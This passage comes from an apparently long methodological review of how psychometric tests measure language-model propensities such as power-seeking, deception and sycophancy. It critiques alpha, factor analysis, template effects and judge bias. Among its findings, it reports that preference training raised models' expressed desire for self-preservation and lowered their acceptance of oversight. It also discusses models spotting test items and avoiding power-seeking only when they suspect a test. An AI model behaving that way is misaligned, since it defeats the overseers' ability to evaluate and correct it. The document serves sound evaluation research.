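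They then had newer models write replacements with more varied instructions, and accuracy fell to 70%. It would be about 50% for equal numbers of indistinguishable questions, so a recognisable difference remained. They reached 70% only by also giving the models topics extracted from the human-written questions. They left these topics out of their final datasets because the human-written questions had gaps of their own.

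Formatting may explain part of the original separation, because the human-written questions always ended with "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did. A difference in the text affects alpha only if it changes the responses. The researchers found that GPT-3.5's rates of risky answers differed by an average of 14 percentage points between human-written and model-written questions on the same behaviour, and Claude 3 Haiku's differed by 23 points.

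In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The same researchers found an inverted answer key in the power-seeking category, which could explain much of this gap if they had not yet corrected it. Also, a difference in averages does not make items depend on one another if it is the same for every model. The two models shifted by different amounts, which suggests that they react differently to the writing, but two models are too few to estimate how much such reactions vary.

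Having people answer the items isolates the effect of the writing from anything language models do when answering. Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, had ChatGPT rephrase each item of an established 18-item questionnaire about body awareness and, from a much less specific prompt, write a new 18-item questionnaire on the same subject. They then randomly assigned 178 people to the three versions.

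| Version | Respondents | Alpha | Second eigenvalue | Threshold | Factors retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 | .84 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Rephrased | 57 | .78 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1 |
| New | 65 | .82 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2 |

The alphas do not differ significantly. An eigenvalue measures how much of the items' variance a factor accounts for. The analysis keeps factors whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, which gives two factors for the new questionnaire and one for the original.

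However, the second factor is almost equally large in both. The threshold depends on the number of items and respondents, and it was lower for the new questionnaire only because nine more people had answered it. In a further test, which used trait scores estimated from an item response model, all three versions were close enough to having one dimension. The study, which Angelelli and colleagues describe as preliminary, gives little reason to think that ChatGPT's items had a different structure, but with about sixty people per version, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

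Rephrasing seemed to change how individual items behaved. The item that people found easiest to endorse in the original ranked eleventh of 18 in the rephrased version. Different people answered the two versions, so some of this change in ranking is due to chance.

### Recognising what an item is about

A language model answering a group of items may detect that they all concern the same trait and answer them according to a general idea of how it should present itself. The details of each scenario then affect its answers less, and the answers agree with one another more than its behaviour in those scenarios would.

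Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this explanation on eight open models. They gave the models established questionnaires about values and personality, written by human researchers. As an alternative measure, they took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five prepared responses, and calculated how likely each model was to generate each response. Ratings by 681 people had already linked many of these responses to particular values or traits.

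On the questionnaires, the models gave similar answers to items about the same value or trait. Song and colleagues report that this consistency disappeared when they used the generation probabilities. These answers also became less consistent when they reworded the questionnaire items to make it less obvious what each one measured.

The rewriting experiment is better evidence for recognition than the switch to generation probabilities, because the models still answered questionnaire items. The switch changed the items, the task and the scoring at once. The probability of a response also depends on its length and on how predictable its wording is, so two responses that express the same value can receive very different scores. But the rewriting may have removed vocabulary that the original items shared, as well as hiding their subject, in which case part of the lost consistency came from shared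 wording.

The two measures also ranked a model's values and traits differently. Two questionnaires on the same values gave rankings that correlated .74 on average, and two on the same personality traits .77. Rankings based on generation probabilities correlated only .11 to .31 with the questionnaire rankings. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which of the prepared responses they identified with, so the low correlations for models do not simply mean that the requests and the questionnaires concern different things.

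Song and colleagues looked at whether one model gives similar answers to related items, whereas alpha depends on differences between models. Recognising items as tests raises alpha if some models do so more readily than others or react more strongly when they do. Suppose half of the models recognise every power-seeking item as a test and never choose the power-seeking option. The other half never recognise the items as tests and choose that option 30% of the time, independently from item to item. Any two items then correlate .18, and a 100-item test has an alpha of .96. The test reliably separates models that recognise its items from models that don't, even though all of them might seek power equally often when they don't suspect a test.

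Generated items may be especially easy to recognise. Romero and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the trade-off in each item concrete and the options directly comparable. This helps respondents understand the choice, but it also shows them what the choice is about. Perez and colleagues used a filter that favoured statements with unmistakable labels, and a label that is obvious to one model is probably obvious to others.

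### Desirable answers

A model that recognises the subject of an item responds uniformly only if it also has a standard answer to that subject. Training can give it one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a preference model on people's choices between responses, then use it to reward a language model for the kind of response people prefer.

Perez and colleagues found that this training greatly increased agreement with statements expressing agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and disagreement with statements expressing psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The preference model largely predicted these changes. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the preference model and the finished language model leaned in the same direction on 95.5% of the 133 behaviours.

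A single source of approval can therefore shift answers about many traits at once. If some models in a sample have had more of this training than others, they will tend to score higher on all the approved traits and lower on all the disapproved ones, so items will correlate even across traits that have little to do with one another. A researcher who reverse-scores the disapproved traits and adds up all the item scores will get a high alpha for something like general good character.

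Perez and colleagues also used the same kind of model to select the items. They filtered candidate statements with the preference model that had been used to train the generator, then used the remaining statements to test models trained in the same way. Statements that were clear-cut for the filter were probably also clear-cut for the tested models, so responses to them would be more uniform than responses to a random sample of the original candidates.

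The same training also made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation and less likely to welcome human oversight, so the approved answer is not always the one safety researchers hope for. An analyst therefore can't identify this source of shared variance just by looking for answers that sound virtuous.

### Habits of agreeing and choosing

A model can acquiesce without recognising what an item is about. A related habit is to favour one answer label or position. Perez and colleagues noticed that their smaller models often chose the same label throughout. In a balanced dataset, a model that always answers yes or always answers no matches the behaviour on 50% of the items. The habit therefore cancels out in the total, but it still links all the items that have the same label.

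The multiple-choice datasets on advanced risks have a similar safeguard, because the answer that shows the behaviour is (A) in half the questions and (B) in the rest. Song and colleagues presented each questionnaire's response scale in both directions and averaged the results.

Romero and colleagues' items have no "agree" option, so they rule out acquiescence in the usual sense, but a model may still prefer options in a particular position. Their prompts list the option that serves the objective first, then the biased option and then the distractor. If the items were administered in that order, a model that favours the first option would appear unbiased on all 28 propensities, and differences in how strongly models favour it would raise the correlations among all the banks. Shuffling the options would turn most of this shared variance into random error.

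### Carry-over within a conversation

When a model answers several items in one conversation, how much its earlier answers raise alpha depends on how long their influence lasts.

Suppose models have no disposition. They answer the first item at random. On each later item, they repeat their previous answer half of the time and answer at random otherwise. Neighbouring items then correlate .50, items two places apart .25 and items three places apart .125. Alpha is .68 for ten items and .67 for 100. It does not rise with test length because each answer affects only the next few. In the earlier example, a chance choice at the beginning influenced all later answers equally, and alpha was .96 for 100 items. A model that describes itself in its first answer and keeps to that description is closer to the earlier example.

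Researchers often shuffle the order of items to deal with such effects. In this example, giving each model a new order would leave alpha unchanged and spread the dependence evenly, so that every pair in a ten-item test correlated at .18. With a fixed order, an analyst could see that neighbouring items correlate most strongly, but after shuffling, the same carry-over would look like a weak disposition common to all ten items.

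Asking each item in a separate conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. It doesn't remove the similar influence between items at the writing stage, where GPT-4o wrote three items in one response. A model can also still recognise in each new conversation that the item is about power and give the answer it learned in training.

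## Can a clean factor structure come from the way items were made?

Researchers who distrust alpha often turn to factor analysis, which uses the whole pattern of correlations between items instead of their average. Items from the same template correlate with one another, so templates can make the items for each disposition form a factor of their own. That pattern would otherwise suggest that the test measures what its designers intended.

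### Two item banks and no disposition

Suppose a researcher wants to measure power-seeking and deception. One prompt produces ten power-seeking items, all set in an IT department, and another produces ten deception items, all set in a sales team. The models tested are equally power-seeking and equally deceptive, and differ only in how they react to the two settings. A model's reaction to an item's setting accounts for 40% of the variance in that item, and reactions to the two settings are unrelated.

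Items from the same bank then correlate .40, and items from different banks correlate zero. With enough models, factor analysis finds two factors. Each item loads .63 (the square root of .40) on its own bank's factor and zero on the other. Each bank has an alpha of .87.

Real factor solutions are rarely this clean. The researcher would probably call the factors power-seeking and deception, although they correspond to the two generation prompts. The analysis correctly shows that the items in each bank share something, but the researcher chose the names. As in a test made from a single template, the correlations would be the same if the dispositions accounted for some or all of the 40%.

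### Which templates go with which dispositions

The next table compares three ways of making the items. In all three, an item's disposition and its template each account for 20% of its variance, and the two dispositions are unrelated. In the last column, the generator acts as a single template for all the items.

| Pair of items | A separate template for each disposition | Both templates used for both dispositions | One generator for everything |
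|---|---|---|---|
| Same disposition, same template | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Same disposition, different template | no such pairs | .20 | no such pairs |
| Different disposition, same template | no such pairs | .20 | .20 |
| Different disposition, different template | 0 | 0 | no such pairs |

When each disposition has its own template, the effects of template and disposition are confounded, as in the two-bank example. This can also make related dispositions look more distinct than they are. If power-seeking and deception actually correlated .60, items from different banks would correlate .12, and the two factors would appear to correlate only .30 (.12/.40).

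If both templates are used to write items for both dispositions, the analyst can separate the effects of template and disposition. Items that share only a disposition correlate .20, and so do items that share only a template. But the analyst has to specify the four factors, two dispositions and two templates, in advance. An exploratory analysis of twenty such items finds three factors instead of four. Before rotation, all twenty items load equally on the largest factor, even though nothing in this example affects all twenty.

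When one generator writes all twenty items, a general factor appears. Every pair of items correlates at least .20, and the first factor accounts for 33% of the total variance. A researcher might take this factor for a general tendency to misbehave. The same correlations would arise if the generator had no effect, each of the two dispositions accounted for 40% of the variance in its own items, and the dispositions correlated .50.

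Romero and colleagues used a separate template (a rubric and a list of contexts) for each of their 28 propensities, but a single generator for all of them. They used one version of the generation prompt for propensities that involve interaction between agents, such as cooperativeness, and another for those that concern a single agent, such as conscientiousness. If someone later finds an interpersonal factor and an individual factor among the propensities, this would make psychological sense, but it would also match the two prompts.

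The battery also has separate banks for power as a value (treating status and control as desirable ends) and the need for power (seeking personal impact or control). Romero and colleagues separate the two because research on human psychology does, and they say nobody has yet shown that the distinction holds for artificial agents. Items from two banks with different rubrics and contexts could form two factors even if the distinction doesn't hold.

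### Parallel analysis and the size of the first factor

Factor analysis finds factors even in random data, because some items correlate by chance. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates random datasets of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data. Both factors in the two-bank example have an eigenvalue of 4.6, and the largest eigenvalue for twenty unrelated items and 200 respondents is usually below 1.8, so parallel analysis would keep both. Parallel analysis rules out chance correlations as the source of a factor, but it can't rule out a shared template, because reactions to a template are real differences between respondents.

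Parallel analysis can find the number of factors a theory predicts even without any respondents. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that runs factor analysis on embeddings of the items' text. In one analysis of an inventory written to measure five domains, parallel analysis kept five factors with the largest of three embedding models, and three and four with the two smaller ones. Ten more runs with different random data gave the same numbers.

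The main analysis in *semanticfa* used the largest model partly because its result agreed with the theory, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Items about one domain are also expected to have similar texts, because they concern the same thing. Still, if the text of the items alone can produce the intended number of factors, finding that number in a set of responses is weak evidence about the respondents.

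Researchers also cite the share of variance that the first factor explains. A large share shows that the items have a lot in common, but not what they have in common. In the generator example, the first factor mixes the generator with both dispositions, and the generator contributes twice as much to it as the two dispositions combined.

General factors can also appear in items that no single author or generator wrote. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 established human questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, compared with about 8% expected if the questionnaires were unrelated.

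The component seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some items, and a score based mainly on those items correlated .86 with the component. Three psychology students rated nearly 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively.

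The ratings explained only 22% of the differences between items, which leaves much about the component unclear. The scoring may also have enlarged the component, because each questionnaire's score came from its strongest factor, and a response habit that affects many items is likely to be part of that factor.

### Fit indices and congruence

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies a structure in advance, and fit indices measure how closely it reproduces the observed correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a structure that fits no better than a model in which all items are unrelated. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least .90 or .95.

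A model with two factors of ten items each fits the two-bank example perfectly. Good fit rules out structures that predict different correlations, such as a single factor behind all twenty items, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both predict the same correlations.

Poor fit is ambiguous too. In Contreras's study, the five-factor model had a CFI of .646, even though it let items load on several factors. Unmodelled template reactions would lower the CFI, but a large number of items also lowers it. Under a stricter model, the CFI was .528 for all 100 retained items and .813 for the 30 with the strongest loadings.

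Contreras therefore relied on Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings of the same items in two analyses. With xᵢ and yᵢ for item i's loadings on a factor in each,

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. Contreras follows the convention of treating factors as equivalent at .95 or above. When each model's 30 runs were split in half, all five factors had a congruence of at least .957 between the halves.

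The two halves contain the same items and the same 25 models, so they differ only in the random sampling of answers. High congruence between them rules out sampling noise as the source of the factors. It can't show whether the factors come from the way the items were made, because whatever the items share is in both halves. In the two-bank example, each model reacts to the IT department the same way in every run, so with enough runs the congruence would be close to 1.

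Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, each time leaving out one developer's models. The factors stayed mostly the same, although the congruence for Verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models. These analyses show how far the structure depends on particular models, but not how far it depends on the items, which were again the same.

Testing whether a factor structure depends on its particular items requires new items on the same subjects. Contreras wrote 20 statements and five scenarios for each of 12 candidate dimensions, and used only the statements to find the factors. The models' statement and scenario scores for the same dimension had an average correlation of −.067. Five scenarios per dimension may give unreliable scores, which would weaken the correlations, and the correlations are for the 12 candidate dimensions rather than the five factors. Even so, the statements produced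 structures that replicated almost perfectly across runs, although their scores were nearly uncorrelated, on average, with scores from scenarios on the same subjects.

### Fewer models than items

Human questionnaires usually have far more respondents than items, but studies of AI models often have far more items than models. With 25 models, each item has 25 scores, and only 24 of these can vary freely once the item's average is fixed. The item correlation matrix therefore has a rank of at most 24, one less than the number of models. With 240 items, at least 216 of the 240 eigenvalues are zero. With only three models, two factors would explain all the variance, whatever the items were about.

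Such a matrix has no inverse, and the usual maximum-likelihood methods need one. Chance correlations are also large with only 25 models. Of the 28,680 pairs among 240 unrelated items, about 1,400 would correlate above .40 or below −.40. A researcher who searches for groups of items that correlate as strongly as those in the two-bank example will find some by chance.

Pooling repeated runs adds rows to the data but no models. Contreras's parallel analysis used 375 rows (15 runs of each model) and suggested 19 factors. He considered this too many, thought most of them were small method factors, and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors.

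The number of rows could also explain the 19 factors, if the random datasets had 375 unrelated rows. Suppose half of each item's variance lies between models and the items otherwise have nothing in common. The differences between models would then spread over 24 dimensions with an average eigenvalue of about 5. The largest eigenvalue from 375 unrelated rows is about 3.2, so most of the 24 dimensions would count as factors even though the items have no real factors behind them.

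Selecting items using data from so few models adds a further bias. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports two 24-item scales, each made of items selected because they correlated strongly with one of two axes found in earlier data. The scales had alphas of .97 and .90, and their scores correlated .96 and .94 with their axes. When the researchers repeated the selection on part of the data and tested the resulting scales on the rest, these correlations averaged .75 and .39. They attribute the .39 partly to the second axis itself, which did not reproduce well with 25 models.

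### Models as survey respondents

*Plausible but Not Valid*, the audit of 37 models as simulated survey respondents, checks the congruence measure itself. Each model answered 68 items as 100 different people, using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The researchers extracted three factors from the model answers to each of four questionnaires, matched them to the factors from the human answers, and calculated the congruence. They also shuffled the item labels 500 times and repeated the matching to see how high the congruence would be by chance.

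| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .828 | .365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .859 | .764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .802 | .708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .770 | .730 | 16 of 37 |

For work performance, the other seven models had no usable factor solution. For work engagement, one of the ten models that did not beat chance had a congruence of .856. This is above .85, the conventional threshold for an identical structure according to the audit, but at least one in twenty shuffled solutions had a congruence that high.

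Chance congruence is high when most loadings are positive and similar in size, because shuffling them changes little. Two unrelated sets of loadings that each average .6, with a standard deviation of .3, have a congruence of about .80. The shuffling test corrects for this, but it doesn't detect templates. The two-bank example would have a congruence of 1 with its intended structure, compared with about .59 after shuffling.

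The audit also used the heterotrait-monotrait ratio to test whether a questionnaire's subscales were distinguishable. This ratio divides the average correlation between items from different subscales by the average correlation within subscales. By convention, a ratio above .85 means two subscales are too similar to count as separate. On average, 67% of the subscale pairs failed this test in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the human answers.

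People wrote these questionnaires, so the added similarity between subscales came from how the models answered them. *Plausible but Not Valid* suggests that a model may, for example, treat a persona as generally hardworking and answer items about different aspects of work to match. The models also received all 68 items in one request, so their earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The researchers present these explanations as hypotheses because they did not repeat this analysis with the items split across several requests.

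Passing the test wouldn't rule out template effects. The ratio is zero in the two-bank example, which suggests perfectly distinct scales, and .50 in the generator example.

### Human factor models and language-model answers

Several other studies have looked for a questionnaire's human factor structure in language models' answers, mostly without success. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In structural misfit, the answers form different factors from those found in people. In factorial collapse, training to be agreeable pushes the answers towards one general factor, which also raises alpha.

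*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) tested the expected factor structure of three questionnaires, including one on aggression and one on mood, and did not recover it with any of the models or prompts. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a few items for every persona it played. The researchers had to leave these items out because an item whose answers don't vary can't be correlated with other items.

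*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) had a more mixed result when it used simulated people to recreate the research behind HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality. A six-factor solution recovered only two of the traits satisfactorily. A seven-factor solution also had factors resembling emotionality and conscientiousness, plus an unexpected one that ranged from bold and adventurous to soft-spoken and leisurely.

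A questionnaire's standard factor structure can fit people's answers poorly too, so a poor match isn't always evidence against the models. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) gave a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire to people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The standard structure had a CFI of only .75 in the human sample, so the researchers did not interpret its fit to the models' answers. An exploratory analysis suggested seven factors for both people and GPT-4, but the human factors largely followed the theory, while the GPT-4 factors were mostly arbitrary. Counting factors without examining the loadings would have hidden this difference.

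Each GPT sample in that study consisted of many sets of answers from one model, at varying or fixed temperatures. If the model answers each item separately, repeated runs like these should produce arbitrary factors, whatever its dispositions. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* but left out alpha and factor analysis because they thought it was unclear how to construct an appropriate sample of models.

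The failures also limit how much of a clean factor structure can be attributed to similar items. Items in a human questionnaire usually share a subject and often some vocabulary, yet the models' answers did not reliably form the corresponding factors. Researchers therefore have to show template effects in the responses rather than assume them from the items' wording.

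## What do published propensity batteries show?

Three studies from 2026 tested broad sets of propensities and reported high alphas, few factors, or both. Language models wrote many of the items in two studies and a person wrote them in the third, but none varied the author while keeping the propensities the same. Readers can still use the published numbers to check several explanations for the agreement the studies found.

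### One factor behind 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* contains 904 scenarios, about 24 for each of its 37 behaviours. Some came from Bloom, an open-source tool that turns a description of a behaviour into scenario ideas. Others came from Petri, a tool that probes models for worrying behaviour. The researchers wrote the rest, drawing on documented incidents and on earlier attempts to make models misbehave. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour.

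In a typical scenario, a user puts growing pressure on the model. For example, one user asks for help with the pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user points out that famous companies also lost money at first, then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a model's score on a behaviour is its average over that behaviour's scenarios.

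The behaviour scores had an average correlation of .54 across the 24 models. With 37 behaviours, the standardised formula then gives

α = 37 × .54 / (1 + 36 × .54) = 19.98 / 20.44 = .977

This matches the reported alpha of .978, apart from rounding. Alpha therefore gives no information beyond the average correlation, and an average of only .20 would have given an alpha of .90.

The researchers admit that 24 models are too few for the usual checks on a factor analysis of 37 behaviours, but they consider the structure robust because several indicators agree. Besides alpha, they cite the average correlation, the share of correlations that are positive (95.3%), the share of variance explained by the first component (60.2%), and a parallel analysis that kept only that component. These indicators are not independent, because they all mainly reflect the tendency of models with a high score on one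 behaviour to have high scores on the others. For example, when 37 scores have an average correlation of .54, the first component must explain at least 55.2% of their variance, and parallel analysis is then certain to keep it.

The researchers calculated alpha from one average per behaviour, which rules out the most familiar template effect. If all the privacy scenarios had the same peculiar setting, a model's reaction to that setting would change its privacy score but would not make privacy scores correlate with sycophancy scores. An artifact can raise this alpha only if it affects many behaviours at once, as a judge, a generator or a conversation format could.

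Some behaviours also overlap in content, such as "privacy" and "privacy protection", or "deception" and "strategic deception". But there are 666 pairs of behaviours, so even a dozen pairs with correlations above .90 would raise the average correlation by less than .01.

### Capability and training

*Pressure Reveals Character* considers whether the general factor is simply capability. The factor scores correlate .72 with capability, so capability accounts for about 52% of their variance. This estimate is rough because it is based on 19 models. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about .39 to .88, so the share could be from 16% to 78%.

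If capability really correlates .72 with the general factor, and is related to the behaviours only through that factor, then among equally capable models the average correlation between behaviours would fall from .54 to .36, but alpha would still be .95. Capability is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the behaviours correlate, though a researcher who looked only at alpha would hardly notice its contribution.

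The researchers also acknowledge that the behaviours may be correlated because developers apply similar training to all of them. Their published scores fit this explanation well. Differences between the nine developers account for about 85% of the variance in the models' overall scores, compared with about 35% expected if developers made no difference. Anthropic's three models are all in the top four, and Mistral's three are at the bottom. Some of this gap may again be due to capability, because some developers have stronger models.

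If shared training produced the factor, models higher on it really would be more honest and less manipulative, so the factor would not be a measurement artifact. But shared training would weaken the researchers' suggestions that training on one behaviour might improve others and that future evaluations could test a few behaviours as proxies for the rest. If the behaviours correlate only because developers train them all at once, a developer who trained just one could break the correlation.

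### The judge and the scenarios

Because one model judged every response, its general impression of a response could have influenced its scores on every behaviour, which psychologists call a halo effect. The judge scored each conversation against criteria written for that scenario, so its impression could carry over from one conversation to another only if a model's responses shared a recognisable feature, such as a cautious tone that raised the judge's scores.

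The researchers checked the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, in two ways. Five people rated each of 50 conversations, and their average scores correlated .84 with the judge's. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated .77 and .72 with the judge's. All three judges preferred Claude models by similar margins, which is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 did not simply favour its own family.

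Neither check rules out a halo effect, because people and other language models may like the same cautious tone as the judge. They would then agree with it about single conversations while sharing its bias. The human study also found that people and the judge often gave similar scores for different reasons. Their agreement on which specific problems a response had was only .11, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that forms an overall impression and then looks for reasons would produce this pattern, but so would vaguely worded criteria.

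A stricter test would use different judges for different behaviours. If GPT-5.2's deception scores correlated with Claude's sycophancy scores as strongly as Claude's deception scores do, a bias peculiar to Claude could not explain the correlation. The 450 conversations are too few for this test, because there are 888 combinations of the 24 models and 37 behaviours.

The scenarios could have a similar effect. In many of them a user keeps pressuring the model, so a model that gives in to persistent users would do badly on sycophancy, manipulation and boundary erosion. The researchers say their generation tools might cause gaps in coverage, but do not discuss whether the tools could make different behaviours correlate.

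### The exception of self-preservation

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the general factor, at −.113. If a judge or generator had raised all the correlations equally, self-preservation should have correlated positively with the other behaviours too, because its scenarios went through the same process. For such an artifact to explain the average correlation of .54, self-preservation would need a strong negative relationship with nearly every other behaviour to offset it. This is probably the best evidence in the study against a pure artifact, though it does not rule out one that affects only some behaviours.

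The format of the scenarios might also explain the exception. In the published self-preservation example, a user asks, without applying pressure, whether the model would want a kill switch removed. A tendency to give in under pressure would therefore have little influence on the answer. We can't tell from one example whether the other self-preservation scenarios are similar.

*Pressure Reveals Character* interprets the negative loading to mean that models with better general alignment are less self-preserving, but its scoring rubric implies the reverse. A response that clearly supports the kill switch scores 5, so a high score means little self-preservation. Unless the researchers reversed these scores before the analysis, which they do not mention, the negative loading means that generally better-aligned models were slightly more self-preserving.

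The loading is too small to support either reading. With 24 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of −.113 runs from about −.49 to .30. Even the most negative correlation in the study, −.26 between self-preservation and resistance to harmful system prompts, is compatible with no relationship. It is safer to describe self-preservation as unrelated to the general factor than as opposed to it.

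Several other behaviours with low loadings had little room to vary. Evaluation awareness loaded .365, and every model scored at least 4.4 out of 5 on it. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, loaded .468 and averaged 4.60. When nearly all models do well, noise makes up more of the remaining differences, so they correlate less with anything else. These low loadings are therefore weak evidence of whether the behaviours belong to the general factor.

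### Comparing scenarios by source

The researchers recorded each scenario's source and released the scores for individual scenarios, so others could test whether the generator contributed to the agreement. Anyone running this test would calculate a separate score for each model on each behaviour from each source (Bloom, Petri or hand-written). They would then compare correlations between different behaviours from the same source, such as deception and sycophancy in Bloom scenarios, with correlations between different behaviours from different sources, such as deception in Bloom scenarios and sycophancy in hand-written ones.

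Suppose the correlations between behaviours averaged .45 when both scores came from the same source and .30 when they came from different sources. About a third of the agreement between behaviours would then depend on having a common source. If both averages were .45, the source would contribute little. Each score should be based on the same number of scenarios, so that noise weakens both kinds of correlation equally. With about 24 scenarios per behaviour divided among three sources, the scores would be fairly noisy.

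Similar averages across sources would not rule out influence from the judge, since the same judge scored all the scenarios. The people who wrote some scenarios and reviewed the others could also have influenced the results, because they may have written or kept mainly scenarios that matched their own idea of a good test.

### Agreeing with contradictory statements

Contreras provides a useful comparison because he wrote his 240 statements himself, guided by research on model behaviour. He had language models comment on them informally. Models then rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, with a fresh conversation for each one. He kept 100 of the statements, which make up his five scales.

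To test whether the scales predict behaviour, he collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. This table also gives the average correlation between items that each alpha implies.

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Average correlation between items | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | .55 | .18 |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | .59 | −.10 |
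| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | .48 | −.14 |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | .57 | .10 |
| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | .45 | .40 |

The items within each scale are highly consistent with one another, but four of the five scales are almost unrelated to what people saw the models do. Deference, the scale with the highest alpha, has a slightly negative correlation with those observations. Only Verbosity correlates much with them, and its 95% interval, from −.18 to .70, includes zero.

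Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the gap. The ratings for Guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse) were the most reliable of the five, yet Contreras estimates that the correlation would still be −.18 if both measures were free of error. Measures that need no raters show a similar gap. Models' self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words they wrote.

Contreras concludes that language models' descriptions of themselves are largely disconnected from their behaviour. He suggests that training shapes how a model talks about itself without making its behaviour match. Another possibility, based on the list of retained items, is that some of the scales mainly measure how readily a model agrees with statements.

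Contreras worded about half of the statements on each of his 12 subjects in the opposite direction to guard against acquiescence, but the scales lost this protection after the factor analysis. He reverse-scored items according to their loadings, and in at least four of the five final scales every item now counts in the same direction. For example, agreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness statements lowers a model's Responsiveness score, and agreeing with any of the ten Boldness statements raises its Boldness score.

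Some of the Responsiveness statements contradict each other. In one, the model treats a user's instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification. In another, it follows them exactly, even if a different approach would work better. Seven of the items come from the original subject of compliance and autonomy. Four of these describe doing what the user says, and three describe the model using its own judgment. Agreement with any of the seven counts against responsiveness.

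Gemma 3 27B had the lowest Responsiveness score, 1.49. Every item is reverse-scored, so its average agreement with the 29 statements was 4.51 out of 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score, 3.79, which corresponds to an average agreement of 2.21. So many of the statements oppose each other that one consistent self-description seems unlikely to produce an average of 4.51. A model with low average agreement may reject both statements in a contradictory pair as too extreme. Agreeing with both statements or rejecting both would make the items correlate and raise alpha.

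The Deference scale has a similar problem, although its statements mostly describe good practice, such as using encouraging language or matching the length of a response to the question. All 26 statements are reverse-scored, so the models' scores of 1.01 to 1.98 mean that every model agreed with them on average. The scale therefore distinguishes strong agreement from very strong agreement. Contreras describes the low scores as models rejecting a deferential picture of themselves, but the differences between models could equally reflect how enthusiastically they endorse favourable statements.

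He acknowledges that acquiescence may have raised the alphas. As reassurance, he reports that the average scores for forward and reversed items within a scale differed by at most 0.22 points. But those averages could be almost equal even if some models agreed with every item and others disagreed with every item.

Acquiescence would also help explain why the models' scores on his statements and on his scenarios were unrelated (r = −.067). In the scenarios, models chose among four responses, so they had nothing to agree with. If this explanation is right, part of the gap between self-report and behaviour comes from the models' tendency to agree with statements, and the study is weaker evidence about whether models can describe themselves accurately.

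His results show that a high alpha can be misleading even when a person writes every item carefully. They are not evidence that a machine generator causes the problem. To test that, someone would have to give the same models machine-written statements on the same 12 subjects.

Contreras also had three language models judge the 2,500 responses. Their ratings of Responsiveness correlated .53 with the self-reports, compared with .18 for the human ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = .04), and he did not correct for testing five scales. Still, a researcher who checked this scale only against language-model judges would have thought it worked quite well.

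### Stable answers and different behaviour

Jung and colleagues used established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, so these items were also written by people. They measured how often a model gave the same answer after a change to the item or the prompt, and did not calculate alpha. GPT-5 reworded each item, and two researchers corrected the rewordings. Jung and colleagues also gave the original and reworded items to 150 people in the United States to see how consistent human answers would be.

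Most of the 17 models were about as consistent as people when the wording changed. They were much less consistent when the response scale was reversed, which should make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B only 19% on the sexism questionnaire, roughly what random choice would produce. These models apparently responded more to an option's position or number than to its meaning.

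The questionnaires also correlated with one another as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do (correlation .47). With 17 models, the 95% interval is about zero to .78, so this result only weakly supports the theory.

Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving house, and advise people facing moral dilemmas. Models with lower sexism and racism scores on the questionnaires tended to show more of these biases in the tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt them in hiring. On the moral dilemmas, questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with the models' advice.

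One explanation is that openly sexist or racist statements trigger behavior learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. All the items in a questionnaire would then draw similar, acceptable answers, and rewording them would change little because the new versions would still be openly sexist or racist. The sexism and racism questionnaires could also correlate because safety training covers both.

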